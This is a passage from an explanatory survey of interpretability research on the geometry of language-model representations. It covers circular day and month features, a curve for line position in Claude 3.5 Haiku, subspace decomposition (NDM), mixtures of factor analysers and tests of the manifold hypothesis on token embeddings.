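There is some evidence that the same features recur in different models. Peng and colleagues compared entries in the largest SAEs for the two embedding models by the texts that activate them. Only about 11,000 of the 131,072 entries (8%) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, including entries for specific topics such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. With a threshold of 0.5, about 21% matched. They haven't yet tested the predictions on a residual stream, where vectors also carry information about spelling, position and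 the next token that a summary of a whole text may not need.

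## Subspaces, curves and regions

Probes, mean differences and SAE entries each measure a property along one direction, and Peng and colleagues assume that a few such directions add up to the whole vector. One direction is enough for sentiment, which mostly runs from negative to positive, but not for the days of the week. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Along the first axis, Monday has the value 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Tilting the axis separates these pairs, but puts the days in an order such as Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday. Two coordinates give every day its own position in the right order around the circle, and going two days ahead is always the same rotation of 103 degrees.

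### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search for such shapes. An SAE is more likely to learn many dictionary entries that point to different parts of a circle than two that span its plane. With only two, most points would need both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Entries pointing to different parts of the circle resemble each other, so the researchers grouped dictionary entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components.

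In GPT-2, one group had the days of the week in order around a circle, another had the months, and a third had the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, which also set the circle's radius, so the whole shape was more like a cone.

A two-dimensional shape could still be two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues tested for two ways in which it might split:

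- The two parts could be independent, like the latitude and longitude of a place. To check this, they rotated the plane step by step and estimated the mutual information between the two coordinates, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The lowest value over all rotations is the score, $S=\min_\theta I(a_\theta;b_\theta)$. On a circle it stays well above zero, because a first coordinate of 1, for example, forces the second to be 0.
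- The parts could be active at different times, like separate features for breeds of dog. Many points would then lie on a common line, so they searched for the narrow straight band that contains the largest share of the points.

Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

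To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 and 10 although it has both circles, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

They then fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the vector at the day's token to a circle. They moved the point to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire vector from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

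The circle from the SAE also worked, although nobody had fitted it to these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, it moved the average logit difference between the original answer and the new one to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted circle (lower is better). The same SAE circle still reached −2.32 at layer 6, where the fitted circle from layer 8 had practically no effect.

This is strong evidence that later blocks read the day from this plane, but weaker evidence that they add days by rotating it, because a block could read off "Monday" and then do the sum in some other way. In the title of their 2026 paper, Feucht and colleagues argue for one such alternative, that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

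### Seven states or one circle

The circle could also consist of seven one-dimensional features whose directions lie in the same plane, with only one active at a time. The toy networks similarly store five features as a pentagon. Correlations could explain the order of the days, for instance if neighbouring days appear in similar texts. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) that traces circular arrangements to correlations in the training data.

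The tests for splitting can't distinguish a real circle from seven mutually exclusive features at the corners of a heptagon. A straight line passes through at most two of the seven corners, so even the best band contains only about two-sevenths of the points, and the features would look as hard to split as a circle.

The two accounts differ about the space between the days. If the circle is one continuous feature, some inputs should land between Monday and Tuesday, and moving the vector there should have an intermediate effect. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

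Gupta and colleagues tested it in more detail, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the vectors for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the vector along the curve at constant speed at layer 2. The model's output changed in steps, hardly changing near a day and changing quickly between days. They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the vector at layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes. Earlier work by Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes, but they had moved the vector at a layer close to the output, where few blocks remain to turn a smooth change into steps.

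The arcs between the days don't seem to represent the time of day either. Adding a clock time moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long push along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, so the hour has a separate direction.

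Uncertainty between two days, another possible meaning of the arcs, doesn't seem to move the vector onto them. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed on one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely.

For weekdays, the evidence favours seven states. Some of the staircase comes from the scores of the weekday tokens, but a weaker staircase remains without them. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity indicates where real inputs fall. Days are also discrete, so a property with many values could behave differently. Even if there are only seven states, describing their order still requires the plane.

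### A curve for position in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies a property with many more values, the number of characters since the last line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track this number to break fixed-width lines in the right places, although it receives only tokens.

A linear probe on the stream after layer 1 predicted this count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but the count's representation was not confined to a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Replacing a vector's component in those six dimensions with the component for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

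A straight line would represent the count badly. To keep 150 positions apart, the model would need some very long vectors, and normalisation removes length, leaving only the angles. Seen from the origin, all the points on a straight line fit within 180 degrees. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using far fewer dimensions.

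This compromise has a side effect called ringing. Gurnee and colleagues started with 150 vectors in a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and squeezed them into five dimensions. The similarity between distant vectors, which had been zero, now fell below zero and then rose again with distance. The real count vectors have the same pattern. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) relates the geometry of such curves to the structure of the property they represent. It reports similar curves for colours by hue, dates of the year and years of the 20th century. The two explanations are complementary, because the property determines which values should be neighbours and the shortage of dimensions makes the curve ripple.

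The model also uses the curve in calculations. Some attention heads compare it with a second curve, which represents the width of the line. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a head applies its query and key matrices, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. This wouldn't work if the count and the width were each represented in one dimension, because the matrices could only rescale the two numbers, and their product doesn't peak where they match.

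One head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

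This curve can also be described using separate features. In a dictionary similar to an SAE's, ten entries each cover a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three are active at a time. Together they reproduce the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent, but the test that counted against a continuous circle for weekdays supports a continuous curve here, because the 150 counts fill the stretches between the ten entries and occur in ordinary text. The curve is also much simpler to reason about once a researcher has guessed what it represents.

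When researchers have such a guess, they can compare several shapes on the same data. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, choose a shape and calculate the distance *dᵢⱼ* it implies between every two labels. On a line, 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible, while on a circle they are neighbours. They then fit a linear projection *P* that reproduces these distances as well as possible,

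$$\min_P\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert P(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d_{ij}^2\big)^2$$

and measure the error on new examples. In small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, dates, times and durations fitted circles, lines or clusters in ways that matched their meaning. Adding noise to the fitted subspaces made the models answer worse, while the same noise in random subspaces hardly mattered. The scores of rival shapes are often close, though, and the method can only choose among the shapes someone has listed.

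### Splitting the whole space into subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces without starting from labels or shapes. They start by observing that many features exclude each other. If the previous token is "the", for example, it can't also be "under". A model can give each group of such features its own subspace, use superposition inside it, and keep the subspaces perpendicular. The small networks they trained on grouped features did this.

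Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), searches for these subspaces as follows:

1. Collect many vectors from one place in the model and multiply them by an orthogonal matrix *R*, which starts out arbitrary.
2. Split the rotated coordinates into groups, for example the first 32, the next 32 and so on. Each group is a candidate subspace.
3. Within each group, find every vector's nearest neighbour, using only the coordinates in that group.
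4. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to make these distances smaller, and keep it orthogonal.
5. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between the groups. If two groups share too much for their size, merge them and continue. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

With *ĥ* for the rotated vectors, *s* for the group and *n\** for the nearest neighbour of vector *n* in that group, step 4 minimises

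$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big)$$

If two independent yes-or-no properties each have their own direction, the texts lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. When the rotated coordinates match the two directions, every corner shares its first coordinate with one other corner and its second coordinate with another, so all nearest-neighbour distances are 0. When the axes are 45 degrees off, the square stands on one corner. Each corner still has a partner in one coordinate, but in the other it is 0.71 away from its nearest neighbour. The average loss is therefore 0.71, and gradient descent can lower it by turning the axes back.

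Information theory also gives a reason to minimise distances to neighbours. The total dependence between the subspaces is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole space, which a rotation doesn't change. Short distances roughly correspond to low entropy, so minimising them makes the subspaces more independent.

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had identified the information that certain circuits pass on. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a different input and measured the effect on the output. If a subspace corresponds to a variable, most of the effect should come from that subspace. They quantified this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

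| Information | NDM | Clusters of SAE entries | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Position of the subject, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Position of the subject, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Name of the subject, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Last two digits of a year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Average, including two versions corrected for size and variance | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

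NDM has the best average, but clusters of SAE entries, which Huang and Hahn adapted from the method of Engels and colleagues, do better on both layer 8 tests before the corrections. The NDM figures are also probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the settings that scored best on these same tests. But NDM's training never uses the model's output, so it can't select a dormant pathway because of its effect on that output, as DAS can.

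To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took a token's vector, searched about a million others for those that point the same way within the subspace, and looked for what their texts had in common. For one occurrence of "a" in layer 4, the matches were all at the token "a" in one subspace, all after "under" in another, all around position 118 in a third, and in texts about licences and permission in a fourth. Each of these subspaces encoded the same kind of information for other tokens, but some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning.

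One test on Qwen2.5-1.5B used prompts that first claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for his field. The model repeated the false claim about 60% of the time. Replacing the value in a 256-dimensional subspace with the value for an invented person, about whom the model has learned no facts, made it repeat the claim every time. Changing a second subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the copying from the prompt. Nobody has worked out the circuits for this task, so these results can't be checked against a known answer, but they are a plausible sign that the subspaces are meaningful.

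### Regions with their own directions

NDM uses the same subspaces for every vector, but the ways in which film reviews differ may have little to do with the ways in which uses of the word "National" differ. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, therefore divide the space into regions and look for directions within each one. They use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It describes a vector *x* in region *k* as

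$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon$$

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of *W*ₖ are a few directions in which its points vary, *z* gives the position along them, and ε is noise. For example, a region might have its centre at (1, 2, 2) and vary along (0.71, −0.71, 0). The point (1.2, 1.8, 2) is then the centre plus 0.28 times that direction.

The points of a region form a stretched cloud with the covariance

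$$C_k=W_kW_k^{\top}+\Psi$$

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with one noise variance per coordinate. To assign a vector, the method works out how likely each region was to produce it:

$$R_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_i,C_i)}$$

Here πₖ is the overall share of region *k*. A vector can therefore belong to a long, thin region even if the centre of another region is closer.

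Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. They chose the initial centres by clustering 4 million vectors, then used gradient descent to make 100 million vectors as probable as possible under the model.

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. The centre of the film region promoted words like "thriller" and "sitcom", while moving along one of its directions promoted "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG". As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000.

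Only the subspace within a region has a definite meaning, not the ten directions that span it. If *Q* is any rotation of the ten directions, then

$$(W_kQ)(W_kQ)^{\top}=W_kQQ^{\top}W_k^{\top}=W_kW_k^{\top}$$

so *W*ₖ*Q* fits the data exactly as well as *W*ₖ. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also had a language model label single directions as semantic or syntactic. The labeller almost always found a pattern. Since another training run could return a rotated set, this says more about how easily one finds patterns at the extremes of any direction than about these ten.

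The noise term makes an MFA depend on the stored coordinates. Suppose the noise is independent in each coordinate, with variance 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.6 and the covariance is 0.4 in absolute value, which a diagonal matrix can't express. An MFA trained on a rotated copy of the model could therefore find different regions, although the two models behave identically. Using the same noise variance for every coordinate would remove this dependence, but separate variances may be useful in practice because they can absorb an outlier coordinate without using one of the ten directions.

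Shafran and colleagues compared MFAs with public SAEs by splitting 50 vectors into parts with each method and measuring what share of the parts' total length came from interpretable parts. The share was 96% for the MFAs and 29% for the SAEs. However, an MFA needs only two main parts, the centre and the offset, whereas an SAE adds up many entries. The standards for interpretability also differed. Graduate students judged the MFA offsets by whether nearby points in the region shared a theme that distant points lacked. A language model judged the SAE entries by whether an existing description of each entry suited the text, so a poor description counted against the entry. The gap is too large to dismiss, but because of these differences its exact size is not very informative.

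The localisation test is more objective. It combines RAVEL's edits to facts about places with the MCQA task, in which the method must change the position of the right answer among several options. For the MFA and the SAE, a mask trained with labels selects the parts to swap. The "masking" column gives results for that supervised method as a separate baseline. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Property | PCA | SAE | MFA | Masking | DAS |
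|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
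| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE on every task and comes close to DAS on several, though PCA beats it on answer position in Llama. Shafran and colleagues trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples, which may explain some of the MFA's lead. In Gemma, the centres alone did as well as the full MFA on the three properties of places, but on answer position they scored 39%, compared with 80% for the full MFA. The model therefore seems to encode a city's continent in which region the activation falls in, and an answer's position in variation within a region.

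For steering, they move the vector part of the way to a centre,

$$x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k$$

instead of adding a direction. On Gemma this roughly doubled the median score for concept and fluency compared with SAEs and the difference of means, and on Llama it raised it by about a third, except at layer 8. ReFT-r1 and prompting still did better. The test was also kind to this method. Moving towards a centre erases part of the original vector, which costs little when the prompt is just "I think that", as it was here. A longer prompt with instructions to follow would show whether the advantage lasts.

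### Whether nearby vectors have similar meanings

Regions, nearest neighbours and NDM all rely on closeness as a sign of shared meaning. Researchers often justify this with the manifold hypothesis, which holds that the vectors lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Such a surface looks flat close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this on the embedding matrices of four models. If a token lies on a smooth surface with *D* dimensions, the number of tokens within a distance *r* of it should grow like *r* to the power of *D*. Doubling the distance should double the number of tokens on a line and quadruple it on a plane. The slope of a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of *r* should therefore be *D*, and a sudden change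 of slope at a short distance counts against a smooth surface.

They also tested a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which may have more dimensions close up than from afar. A rope, for instance, is three-dimensional to an ant and one-dimensional from across the room. For a fibre bundle, the slope may fall with distance but not rise.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a smooth surface | Tests that reject a fibre bundle | Median dimension, short distances | Median dimension, longer distances |
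|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejects a smooth surface for only about one token in a thousand, roughly the rate of false positives expected at a significance level of 0.001 without correcting for the number of tokens. However, Robinson and colleagues report that their smallest *p*-values, all below one in a million, do account for multiple tests, and a single real exception would refute the hypothesis for the whole vocabulary. Failing to reject a smooth surface for the other tokens doesn't show that there is one. A strongly curved surface could also produce the rejections.

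The irregular tokens are mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Some have several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing these tokens will get less stable answers, but they leave measuring this to future work.

The varying dimensions matter more for everyday use than the few rejections. At GPT-2's median slope of 389, increasing the distance by 1% includes about 48 times as many tokens (1.01^389 ≈ 48), so the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than many other tokens. Where the slope is 5, the same increase adds only about 5% more tokens, so a short distance is much more informative. A fixed distance cut-off for "similar" therefore means different things in different parts of the vocabulary.

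These results concern token embeddings only. In later layers, the surrounding text also moves the vectors. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in a day of the week and examined the vectors for those days in the plane of the weekday circle. Vectors for the same day were typically 0.65 circle radii from their average, so the vectors for two random occurrences of Monday were about 0.92 radii apart, slightly more than the 0.90 between the averages of neighbouring days.

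Most of this spread was unrelated to the day. Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, and the days formed seven clusters with little between them. The context had shifted all seven days together, and removing that shift made distance a good guide to the day.

Neighbouring regions are only loosely related in meaning too. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare each of 670 regions with the three regions whose centres were closest. At least one neighbour had the same theme in 61% of cases, but all three did in only 20%.

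Distance in the full residual stream is hard to interpret partly because two texts can be similar in many ways at once. In Huang and Hahn's example from GPT-2, the neighbours of one occurrence of "a" shared its previous token in one subspace, its position in another and its topic in a third. Distance in the full stream adds up all these differences, and those that vary most count most, whether or not they relate to meaning.
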